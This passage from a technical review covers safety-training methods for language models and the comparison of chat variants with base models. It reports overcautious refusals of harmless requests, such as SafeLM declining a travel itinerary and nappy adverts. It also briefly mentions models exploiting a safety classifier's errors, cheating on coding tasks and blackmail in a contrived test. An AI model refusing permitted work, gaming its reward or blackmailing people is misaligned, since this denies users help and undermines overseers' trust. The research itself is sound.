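### Safe RLHF: helpfulness under a cost limit

*Safe RLHF* (2023) keeps the two judgements apart throughout training. A reward model R learns from helpfulness labels, and a cost model C learns from harmfulness labels. RL then looks for the most helpful model whose average cost stays within a limit d:

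maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

To solve this, the method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the result as:

E[R(x, y) − λ(C(x, y) − d)]

Suppose that shoplifting tips have a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1 (these scores are invented). The limit d affects both answers equally, so it can be ignored when comparing them. At λ = 0.5, the tips score 3 − 1 = 2 and the refusal scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so training favours the tips. At λ = 2, the tips score 3 − 4 = −1 and the refusal scores 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Training favours the refusal once λ is above about 0.83.

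The developer doesn't have to find this value by hand. Training alternates between updating the model and updating λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that read images, gives the rule:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλJ

J is the average cost measured against the limit, and α is the step size. While the model is too harmful, J is positive and λ rises. Once the model is within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The update uses the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ above zero.

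*BeaverTails* reports that Safe RLHF lowered the harmfulness scores, or "costs", of Alpaca-7B's answers to prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. This evidence is weak because the scores came from the same kind of cost model used in training. In an independent test by Kim and colleagues, human annotators rated 93% of the Safe RLHF model's answers safe, compared with 43% for the SFT model it was trained from.

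The main weakness of Safe RLHF is that it limits only the average cost of a model's answers. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero, so a model could meet a limit of zero while giving a very harmful answer one time in ten. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee meeting even the average limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

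### SafeDPO: safety labels inside DPO

Kim and colleagues replace the average limit with an absolute one, under which the ideal model gives every unsafe answer a probability of zero. They set the reward of an unsafe answer to minus infinity in the exact solution above, which makes the factor exp(r/β) zero for unsafe answers and leaves all the probability to safe ones. This requires the reference model to give some probability to a safe answer for every prompt, a reasonable assumption because a refusal is always possible.

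In practice the method mostly changes the training pairs, in three ways:

| Preferred answer | Other answer | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keeps the pair |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the two, so the safe answer wins |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards the pair |

DPO then runs on the new pairs without a reward model, a cost model or new sampling. An optional setting, Δ, increases the gap that training aims for between safe and unsafe answers. In the worked example above, a Δ of 2 changes the margin from 0.5 to −1.5 and the loss from 0.474 to 1.70. This makes the next update on that pair more than twice as strong, so training keeps widening the gap after ordinary DPO would have slowed. Kim and colleagues prove that Δ does not change the ideal solution, but a value of 50 made their model less helpful.

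On XSTest, SafeDPO gave safe responses to all 200 unsafe prompts, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF, but it also refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2%. That is 31 fewer unsafe answers and 23 more needless refusals. A simpler fix, which only removed pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe, gave safe answers 26.5% of the time. Most of SafeDPO's gain therefore seems to come from the swapped pairs, which train the model directly against unsafe answers that annotators had found helpful. SafeDPO also gave a high share of safe answers with Δ set to zero.

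Five annotators then rated two answers from each model to each of 100 questions. They gave SafeDPO 0.943 for safety and Safe RLHF 0.932, a difference too small to rank them. Both scored about 0.50 for helpfulness, far below the SFT model's 0.868, a loss that automatic scoring had not shown. Kim and colleagues say the annotators used a different definition of helpfulness from the one behind the training data. They also suspect that GPT-4, which scored the answers in one of the automatic tests, favours safe answers even when asked only about helpfulness. The questions were often harmful, so the training was meant to cause some loss of helpfulness, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss was unnecessary.

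### A safety classifier as the reward

Safe RLHF and SafeDPO need people to compare answers. A developer can instead use a safety classifier to score each answer during RL. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests this with Qwen3Guard, a model that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe and detects refusals.

The team started from Qwen3-4B, a finished chat model that can answer directly or reason first. They took plain and adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and had the model answer each one eight times. They dropped any prompt whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, since the RL method learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. About 20,000 examples remained across the direct and reasoning modes.

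In the first experiment, a response received a reward of 1 if the classifier labelled both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. This reward favours refusing everything, because a refusal is almost certain to receive 1, while a careful response that the classifier accepts 80% of the time averages 0.8, however useful it is. All the training prompts were harmful, so training also never penalised the model for refusing harmless ones.

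The second experiment used a hybrid reward. A separate model scored each answer for helpfulness, and that score became the reward, capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe answers. Refusing was still better than giving an unsafe answer, but a safe, useful answer was best. For the shoplifting question, this might be advice on where to find free food.

The table gives percentages. Two other models judged safety, because the model had trained against Qwen3Guard and might have learned to exploit its mistakes.

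| Mode and training | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refused | Wins on a chat test (Arena-Hard v2) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before RL | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 41.7 |
| Direct, safety reward only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 42.0 |
| Direct, hybrid reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning, before RL | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 55.9 |
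| Reasoning, safety reward only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 53.1 |
| Reasoning, hybrid reward | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 51.2 |

The safety-only reward produced a model that refused about 96% of the time, but its mathematics and coding scores hardly changed. A developer who checked only safety and standard benchmarks could have missed the problem. The hybrid reward cut refusals to 5–6% and kept most of the safety gain, though the amount kept depends on the judge. The hybrid model scored only two or three points below the safety-only model with WildGuard as the judge, but 13 to 16 points below it with Qwen3-235B. Answers that engage with a harmful request are harder to judge than refusals, so some of the difference between the two judges' results may be disagreement about borderline cases.

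The Qwen team reports a single refusal rate and does not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If that rate covers the whole test set, where nine in ten prompts are harmful, the hybrid model handled most harmful requests without refusing them, which is a different kind of safety from the refusals in the SFT datasets.

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards refusals directly and includes harmless prompts to prevent blanket refusal. A refusal earns points if the prompt is labelled harmful and loses the same number if it is not. An answer to a harmless prompt can also earn a bonus if it is more helpful than average. The method needs only one label per prompt, and it uses a simple check for refusal phrases instead of a safety classifier. But the reward covers only the final answer and the format, so it does not assess the content of the reasoning before the answer.

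### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model can set out harmful details in its reasoning even when it refuses in its answer. Training for mathematics and coding can also weaken refusals that it learned earlier.

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) repairs such models with SFT on their own output. It puts a note before each harmful prompt to tell the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes its reasoning and a refusal, a safety classifier removes unsafe results, and training then uses the prompt without the note. This is close to Llama 2-Chat's safety context distillation, but the examples include reasoning. The model answers harmless prompts as usual, and the classifier filters those answers too.

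Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%. Its needless refusals on XSTest rose from 0.8% to 2.8%, and its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Lee and colleagues used the same family of classifier, Llama Guard 3, to filter the training data and to measure harm, which may overstate the method's safety gains. On one of the seven models they tested, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning on examples from a larger teacher model led to better safety but weaker reasoning.

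The note before the prompt is essential. When Lee and colleagues left it out, they kept a prompt only if five ordinary answers to it were all safe. The remaining data mostly covered requests that the model already handled well, and safety on Qwen3-8B did not improve. The reasoning usually matters too. When they removed it from the refusals, the combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals rose from 29.5% to 44.4% on a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters, but the rate fell slightly on the smallest Qwen3 model.

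Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use RL and reward the reasoning itself. GPT-4o scores each response to a harmful prompt on four points:

- whether the reasoning assesses the safety of the request
- whether the reasoning and the answer are both free of harmful content
- whether the answer agrees with the reasoning
- whether the refusal comes with useful advice.

The reward is the sum of the four scores. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The first two columns give the percentage of safe responses, and the third gives a safety score for the reasoning. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 SFT examples with reasoning written by a larger model. The single-reward row uses GRPO, a common RL method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

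| Training | Harmful requests (StrongReject) | Adversarial requests (WildJailbreak) | Safety of reasoning (BSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 53.2 | 24.6 |
| SFT on 100 prompts | 56.9 | 64.0 | 30.5 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 99.0 | 89.6 | 45.4 |
| RL with a single safety reward | 92.0 | 99.2 | 27.3 |
| SAVeR², all four rewards | 99.0 | 98.4 | 77.9 |

RL with a single safety reward made nearly all answers to adversarial requests safe but hardly changed the reasoning score, which improved greatly with the four rewards. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for agreement between reasoning and answer, the overall score on the BSA test fell from 78.0 to 47.9. Removing the reward for harmless content harmed the answers most, reducing safe responses to adversarial requests to 66.4%.

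SAVeR² also made the model refuse too often. Without rewards for answering harmless prompts, the model refused 48% of the harmless prompts in three tests designed to provoke needless refusals, up from 5% before training. With those rewards, it refused 22%, but its average safety fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The answer scores in the table match the version trained without the rewards, so a usable model would be slightly less safe than the table suggests.

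To protect other skills, Sun and colleagues train on safety and reasoning tasks together and compare the parameter changes that each would cause. If the safety change g_s points against the reasoning change g_r, they remove the opposing part:

g_s′ = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r, when ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ < 0

The corrected change is at right angles to the reasoning change, so a small step along it should leave reasoning performance about the same. Null-space projection uses a similar idea. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on a mathematics test with this correction and 90.6% without it.

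### Which stage does most of the work?

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and SFT. The team measured unsafe answers, needless refusals, choices in ethical dilemmas, cheating on programming tasks and behaviour on 50,000 real user prompts. The two versions of each model were "remarkably similar" across these tests. This surprised the team, which concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

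Google has not released Gemini's base models, SFT data or SFT-only checkpoints, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison, and the team warns against applying the result to other model families. The experiment also doesn't show that a developer could skip RL. SFT data often contains answers written by models that have already been through RL, and a new model trained on those answers can learn behavior that came from RL. The openly released Olmo 3 shows a similar pattern, but its SFT answers also came from other companies' finished chat models.

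Preference training may have improved safety more in older experiments because their SFT examples were worse. Touvron and colleagues found that their human-written examples varied a lot in quality, and that RL removed the worst answers from the model's output. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, the number of prompts that made their 7-billion-parameter model break the safety rules fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. In the SafeDPO experiments, preference training raised safety from 43% to 94%, but the SFT dataset had contained many unsafe answers, so preference training had to correct faults that better data might have avoided.

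Reinforcement learning can also be similar to SFT in practice. For much of its "RL" stage, Llama 2-Chat used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and then trains on the highest-scoring one, using the same method as SFT. The smaller Llama 2-Chat models trained on the highest-scoring answers from the 70-billion-parameter model.

Lee and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of SFT and RL. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with ThinkSafe, which uses SFT, and with GRPO, an RL method, using the same prompts and safety classifier. The combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals was 29.7% after ThinkSafe and 37.0% after GRPO. GRPO scored slightly higher on reasoning tests, 45.7% to 44.0%, but took 21 hours to train instead of three. A third method, in which the model wrote new answers throughout training and had them corrected token by token, matched ThinkSafe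 on safety and GRPO on reasoning but took 37 hours. The comparison covers only one very small model that had already been through safety training, and Lee and colleagues warn that ThinkSafe may not work on a base model that hasn't.

SAVeR² doesn't settle the question either, because its SFT stage used only 100 prompts. STAR-1 is a fairer comparison. SFT on its 1,000 examples did as well as SAVeR² on ordinary harmful requests, but RL was better on adversarial requests and, with the right rewards, much better at keeping the reasoning safe. RL also greatly improved how Qwen3-4B, a finished chat model, handled adversarial prompts. With good data, SFT seems able to teach most ordinary refusals, while RL helps most with requests that fixed examples cover poorly.

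A fault that comes from SFT can still be hard to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that deleting SFT examples with an undesirable trait often worked surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines in SFT-only Gemini include blackmail in a highly contrived test and confusion about dates.

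## Can safety be trained in before the chat stage?

SFT, preference training and RL all start from a finished base model, which has been trained on a great deal of harmful text before it is trained to refuse. Several teams have moved safety training earlier, into pretraining or the mid-training stage that follows it. Their base models produce less harmful text than ordinary ones. It is harder to tell how much safer the resulting chat models are, partly because safety SFT hides most of the difference.

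### The case for starting earlier, and the objections

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that "alignment is not unlearning": post-training suppresses harmful behaviour that a model learned in pretraining but does not remove it, so the behaviour can return when later training does not address safety. If harmful material is presented in a responsible context from the start, post-training should have less harmful behaviour to suppress.

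One objection is the computing required. A developer can repeat SFT in hours or days, but changing the pretraining data means processing all the text and training again from scratch. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) needed about 3,200 GPU-hours to process 100 billion tokens, after making their software at least five times faster. At that rate, the 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens of Olmo 3 32B would take 176,000 GPU-hours, about 15% of the GPU time used for that model's base stages. A large laboratory could manage this, but correcting a mistake in the labels would mean repeating the pretraining.

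Removing harmful text can also remove useful knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this with very small models trained on invented facts about drugs and their effects. They counted questions about what a drug does as harmless, even if the effect was dangerous, and questions about which drug would cause a dangerous effect as harmful. When they removed only the harmful kind of text, the model still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time under an attack that supplied the start of its reply, apparently by reversing facts it had learned from harmless text. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought harmful answers close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of that fall was inevitable because some of the legitimate questions were about dangerous side effects, but real patients ask those questions too.

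Early safety training might also make a model refuse too often. The evidence comes from small models. The largest model any of these teams pretrained from scratch has 4 billion parameters, and the largest they mid-trained has 8 billion.

### Rewriting the web

Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of a web-based corpus. Two classifiers scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the researchers used the higher score. They kept documents that scored 0 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 as textbook chapters, podcasts, conversations and other educational formats. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.

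The team rewrote documents that scored 4 or 5 as dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. It then turned these dialogues into short articles with a moral lesson. In total, it produced more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

The team also inserted a special token, called a harmfulness tag, at random positions in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, so that the model would associate the tag with harmful content. At each step, an optional generation method checks how likely each candidate continuation is to produce the tag next, and discards the half most likely to produce it.

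Base models often fail to answer requests of any kind, as GPT-3 did with the shoplifting question, so Maini and colleagues turned harmful requests into unfinished texts and let the models continue them. A classifier judged whether each continuation carried out the harmful behaviour. The attack success rate (ASR) was 44% for the standard base model and 11% for the safety-pretrained model.

The team then fine-tuned both models on the same general chat data and safety examples from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Afterwards, both had an ASR near zero on four sets of harmful requests. Because safety SFT had taught both models to refuse nearly all of these requests, the tests could not show any remaining difference between them.

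The models did differ after the team fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics problems, a step that often weakens refusals. The table shows how ASR then varied with the pretraining data.

| Pretraining data | ASR after safety SFT and mathematics training (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered data | 38.8 |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8 |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
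| Plus moral lessons | 20.0 |
| Plus harmfulness tags | About 8 |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never shown unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The refusal dialogues and moral lessons together lowered ASR by 13.6 points, so much of the benefit came from examples of the behaviour that SFT normally teaches. Timing also seems to matter, because adding the tags only during SFT left ASR at about 30%.

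The average score on nine standard tests was almost the same for models trained on unfiltered data (42.8%) and models trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons (42.9%). The second group may still have lost some knowledge, because the models were too weak for some of the tests to detect a loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, they scored between 27% and 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

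### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li and colleagues added safety judgements to the pretraining text without otherwise changing it. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits each document into segments of up to 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible. A small version of Qwen3Guard labels each segment as safe or unsafe, and the label is inserted directly after the segment. An unsafe label also names the type of harm and is followed by an end-of-text marker. The model therefore learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if it is harmful. A variant adds a short hint about the content of the next segment.

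The team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, then tested them on the unfinished harmful texts from Maini and colleagues.

| Base model | ASR on unfinished harmful texts (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 9.89 |
| With safety judgements | 2.92 |
| With safety judgements and hints | 1.01 |

The ordinary model in this study has an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.89%, lower than the 11% for the safety-pretrained model in the 2025 study. The two studies used different pretraining data, and the web pages used here had already been filtered for quality and safety. Their scores therefore can't be compared directly, and the useful figure is the drop in ASR within each study. A low ASR in this experiment may also mean that the model started a harmful text and then stopped, rather than continuing it harmlessly.

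Another experiment separated the effects of pretraining and post-training. An attacker supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, and a judge model checked whether the chat model went on to comply. Without any safety judgements in its training data, the model complied 64.2% of the time. Adding them only in pretraining did not help (65.5%). Adding them only in post-training cut the rate to 17.7%, and adding them in both stages cut it to 7.5%. Post-training accounted for most of the reduction, and the earlier training helped only when post-training used the same format.

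This protection also depends on who controls the model. In its main fine-tuning tests, the team assumed that the developer could mix some original training examples into any later data and adjust the chat template. Anyone who releases an open-weight model gives up control over both measures. Without them, ASR after harmless fine-tuning rose from zero to 20.75%.

Li and colleagues criticise SafeLM, the model from the 2025 study, for refusing harmless requests. It declined to write a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, calling the style culturally inappropriate, and refused to help advertise nappies. On 300 ordinary instructions, a judge model rated 88.7% of SafeLM's answers helpful, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 96.0% for the model trained with safety judgements. SafeLM also scored about half as high as the other two on a test of following exact instructions.

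Maini and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They mention a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction, but later report no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The criticism of SafeLM as a released model seems fair, but it doesn't show that rewriting the pretraining data caused the problem. SafeLM's SFT also differed from that of the other two models, and its answers won 38% of comparisons against a reference model's, while theirs won 22–23%.

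### Safety mid-training

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoid repeating pretraining by starting with finished base models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and training them on about 200 million tokens before any SFT. They assume that a safe answer, like any other good answer, requires the model to work out what the user wants, recall relevant facts and consider the consequences. For instance, knowing how account security works helps a model both guide a user who is locked out of an account and recognise an attempt to break into someone else's.

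The training data starts from about 185,000 prompts, 77% of them harmless and 23% harmful. A quarter of the harmful ones are disguised. The base model processes each prompt in two steps:

1. It writes a structured document about the request, with seven headings: the task, the goal of a good response, relevant knowledge, constraints, possible consequences, the best way to respond, and how to verify the facts.
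2. It uses the document to write a reasoning trace and an answer. For a harmful prompt, the trace explains what damage an answer could do and leads to a refusal or a safe alternative.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checks whether the reasoning uses the facts correctly, whether the argument is coherent, and whether the answer agrees with a reference answer and the prompt's safety label. A result must pass every check and score at least four out of five for quality. If none does, the base model tries again using Qwen3-32B's feedback, for up to three rounds. About 92% of the reasoning traces passed the checks, but only 61% of the documents did on the first attempt.

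The base model writes this text from instructions that include the safety label, a reference answer and background facts, so the method doesn't show that a base model can work out safe behaviour unaided. Text from a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave similar results before SFT, which suggests that the format and content of the data matter more than which model writes it.

The table shows average ASR on seven safety tests and "utility", the average score on seven tests of general ability. The SFT stage used about 10,000 examples with reasoning that each model had written itself. The examples were either all general or half general and half safety.

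| Training | 1.7B: ASR | Utility | 4B: ASR | Utility | 8B: ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.4 | 29.8 | 34.1 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 70.3 |
| Base, then general SFT | 26.3 | 51.1 | 13.6 | 59.4 | 11.6 | 70.7 |
| Base, then mixed SFT | 17.2 | 52.0 | 10.8 | 65.6 | 12.6 | 73.6 |
| Mid-trained | 8.4 | 58.6 | 6.6 | 73.1 | 4.9 | 77.1 |
| Mid-trained, then general SFT | 11.2 | 61.7 | 7.6 | 74.9 | 5.1 | 78.2 |
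| Mid-trained, then mixed SFT | 8.9 | 60.9 | 5.5 | 74.9 | 3.4 | 78.1 |

Mid-training cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 72% to 81% and raised utility at every model size. But the mid-trained models are no longer base models in the usual sense. About half of their training records, the reasoning traces and answers, are in the chat template, with a system prompt, user message and assistant reply. The tests used a similar system prompt, so the mid-trained models had already been trained on about 180,000 examples in the test format, while the base models had been trained on none.

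The utility scores show the effect of this practice. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model scored 23.7% on HellaSwag, where guessing would give 25%, and 5.0% on TruthfulQA. After mid-training, those scores rose to 53.7% and 44.3%. A model is unlikely to gain that much knowledge from 200 million tokens, so most of the rise probably comes from learning to answer in the expected format.

A model fine-tuned only on general data is a better comparison than the untouched base model. On the 4-billion-parameter model, general fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 34.1% to 13.6% with no harmful prompts in the data, which is three quarters of the drop that mid-training achieved. The share was two thirds on the 8-billion-parameter model but only a fifth on the smallest model. This control still included some safety training, because the system prompt in the general examples described the assistant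 as safe and told it to consider the consequences of its response.

After the same SFT, the mid-trained models still had about half the ASR of the ordinary models or less. They also kept most of their safety when later training contained only general data. The same was true in RL. Zhao and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts that were either all general or half general and half safety. Removing the safety prompts and rewards lowered safety by 13.2 points for the ordinary model and 1.4 points for the mid-trained model.

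The claim that the training stage itself matters is less certain. On the 4-billion-parameter model, ASR was 22.8% when the team used the reasoning data for ordinary SFT and 7.5% when it used the same data for mid-training. The gap is surprisingly large, since the two procedures differ mainly in whether the prompt counts towards the loss, how the software groups examples, and how many times it goes through the data. Some of the SFT results are also erratic. After SFT on safety examples written by Claude, the ordinary models had an ASR of 8.0%, 26.8% and 7.0% in order of size. Zhao and colleagues give one figure for each setting and no repeat runs, so readers can't tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

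Mid-training takes much less compute than changing the pretraining data. Generating the data took three to five days per model on a workstation with four GPUs, and training took four to 14 hours. However, the wrong data mix can make a model refuse too many harmless prompts. When the data contained only harmful prompts, the attack success rate fell to zero, but the 4-billion-parameter model refused 88% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When harmful prompts made up 25% of the data, it refused fewer than 10%.

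### What a model reads last

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether a short stretch of text at the end of pretraining can still affect a model after SFT has apparently erased the difference it made. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source: general web text, more heavily filtered web text, discussion of values and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

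All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen for general answer quality. The team ran these two stages with three random seeds. After SFT, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model refused 88.2%, and the two scored similarly on general ability. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text model and by 24.0 points in the safety-text model. The spread between seeds was less than one point.

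The order of the text mattered as well. Two more copies were trained on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. On XSTest's harmful prompts, DPO lowered refusal by 34.8 points when the safety text came last and by 50.7 when it came first. Lu and colleagues also used GRPO to train the web-text and safety-text models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and by 6.1 in the safety-text model. The safety text also did better in a test on a different model, Pythia 1B.

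The evidence is weaker that the text has to be about safety. The text discussing values contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, which suggests that the model wasn't simply copying refusal phrases. But after DPO, the model trained on synthetic educational text did not differ significantly from the safety-text model in overall refusal. The team also repeated only the later stages with different seeds, so we don't know how much the result would vary if they repeated the final stretch of pretraining.

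The effect shrank as the 500 million tokens made up a smaller share of the model's training. The difference in lost refusal was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion, which is closer to the amount of text current models are trained on. Keeping the proportion at 1% after 4 trillion tokens would take about 40 billion tokens of safety text. Zhao and colleagues got large effects with far less data on fully trained Qwen3 models, perhaps because their examples showed the model how to answer a user, while most of the safety text here did not.

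Keeping more refusals also didn't clearly make the model less harmful. The safety-text model refused more harmless prompts, scored 0.9 points lower on general ability, and had at most a weak advantage when a classifier judged its answers for harm. Lu and colleagues describe the effect as a broad tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to identify dangerous requests.

### How a safer base model changes the measured gain

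Early safety training can make the later stages look less effective, even when the final model is safer. In the mid-training experiment, mixed SFT lowered the ASR of the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model by 23.3 points, from 34.1% to 10.8%, but lowered that of the mid-trained model by only 1.1 points, from 6.6% to 5.5%. Ranking the two chat models by improvement over their starting points would therefore favor the one that gives unsafe answers about twice as often.

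Measuring both from the ordinary base model gives gains of 23.3 and 28.6 points, which ranks them correctly. Outsiders can do this only if the developer releases a checkpoint saved before the safety data was added. If the first public checkpoint comes after mid-training, the "base" model's score already includes part of the safety gain, and outsiders can't tell how much.

In the final-window experiment, the web-text and safety-text models looked interchangeable after SFT, and a difference appeared only after further training. This suggests that developers can release every score and still leave out relevant information. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report the data used last in pretraining along with a model's test results.

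## How can a chat variant be compared fairly with its base model?

Even when a developer releases every checkpoint, subtracting a chat variant's attack success rate (ASR) from its base model's can misstate the safety gain. A base model may avoid helping with a harmful request only because it fails to answer, as GPT-3 did with the shoplifting question. If the test counts that failure as safe behaviour, post-training will seem to improve safety less than it did, or even to reduce it.

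A base model's score can also vary widely with small changes in format. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model 200 unsafe prompts and supplied the first few characters of each answer. The share of harmful answers was 42.4% with one opening and 0.2% with another that used the same word but different punctuation and spacing. After the safer opening, the model tended to reason about the request before responding. An apologetic opening made it refuse harmless requests as well. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so no single figure describes how safe this base model is.

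### Four models to compare against

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates (ASRs) can support a claim about safety only if they are valid measurements of comparable quantities. Its analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A reported safety gain can be misleading in the same way if the comparison model doesn't fit the claim.

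| Comparison model | Question it answers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The raw base model | How differently does the chat variant behave from the model it was made from? | A failure to answer may count as safe |
| The base model prompted with a few example dialogues | What did training add beyond what a prompt can bring out? | The prompt may itself ask for safe behaviour |
| The general-only control | What did the safety data add? | General data often contains refusals |
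| The developer's earlier chat model | Is the new release safer than the one it replaces? | The base model, data and methods may all have changed |

Lin and colleagues showed how much the choice of prompt matters. They rated Llama 2 7B's answers from 1 to 5, for helpfulness on ordinary requests and for safety on harmful ones.

| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base, bare template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
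| Base, the same plain examples each time | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Base, examples chosen to resemble each request | 3.98 | 2.17 |
| Base, URIAL prompt | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Meta's chat variant | 4.10 | 5.00 |

When prompted with examples chosen for each request, the base model was almost as helpful as the chat variant but still very unsafe. The chat variant's safety gain is 2.83 points over the base model prompted this way, 3.43 over the base model with the bare template, and only 0.71 over the base model with URIAL. The raw comparison, which uses the bare template, therefore gave the largest gain in this case. The URIAL prompt already includes a request for safe behaviour, so the 0.71 figure measures what training adds to a safety prompt.

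Comparing the chat model with a control fine-tuned only on general data avoids the problem of unanswered requests, because both models have learned to converse. Liu and colleagues made such a control for K2-Chat by leaving out the safety data, and it gave safe responses to only 20.5% of HarmBench prompts and 3.2% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

The same approach can isolate a single feature of the safety data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, started from the base versions of four models because the official chat variants had already been through other instruction training. They trained every model on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals. When the refusals explained the danger without a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", Llama 3.1 8B answered 71% of a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful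 ones, up from 39%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. An official chat variant could not have isolated this effect, because its training would have differed in too many other ways.

Comparing a release with the developer's earlier chat model is most useful to people deciding whether to upgrade. It can't show which change made the new model safer or expose faults that both models share.

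### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, testers give the same 400 harmful prompts to a base model and its chat variant and sort the answers into three groups.

| Model | Harmful | Incoherent | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 120 | 200 | 80 |
| Chat variant | 60 | 0 | 340 |

ASR falls from 30% to 15%, an absolute reduction of 15 percentage points and a relative reduction of 50%. If the testers exclude the incoherent answers, the base model gave 120 harmful answers out of 200, or 60%. The absolute reduction is then 45 points and the relative reduction 75%, even though the chat variant's answers have not changed.

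A less coherent base model could reverse the result. If it had given 40 harmful answers, 340 incoherent ones and 20 safe ones, its ASR would be 10%, and the chat variant would appear more dangerous.

Setting incoherent answers aside can still leave the comparison unfair, because the 60% comes from the 200 prompts that the base model could answer, while the 15% comes from all 400, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. Comparing both models on the same 200 prompts is better. If the chat variant gave harmful answers to 40 of them, the harmful rate falls from 60% to 20%. These 200 prompts may still be unusual, for example because they read more like ordinary web text, so testers should publish all three counts so that readers can see how much the result depends on the incoherent answers.

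The 400 prompts are also only a sample of the harmful requests that people might make. If the two models had answered separate random samples of 400 prompts, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point fall would be:

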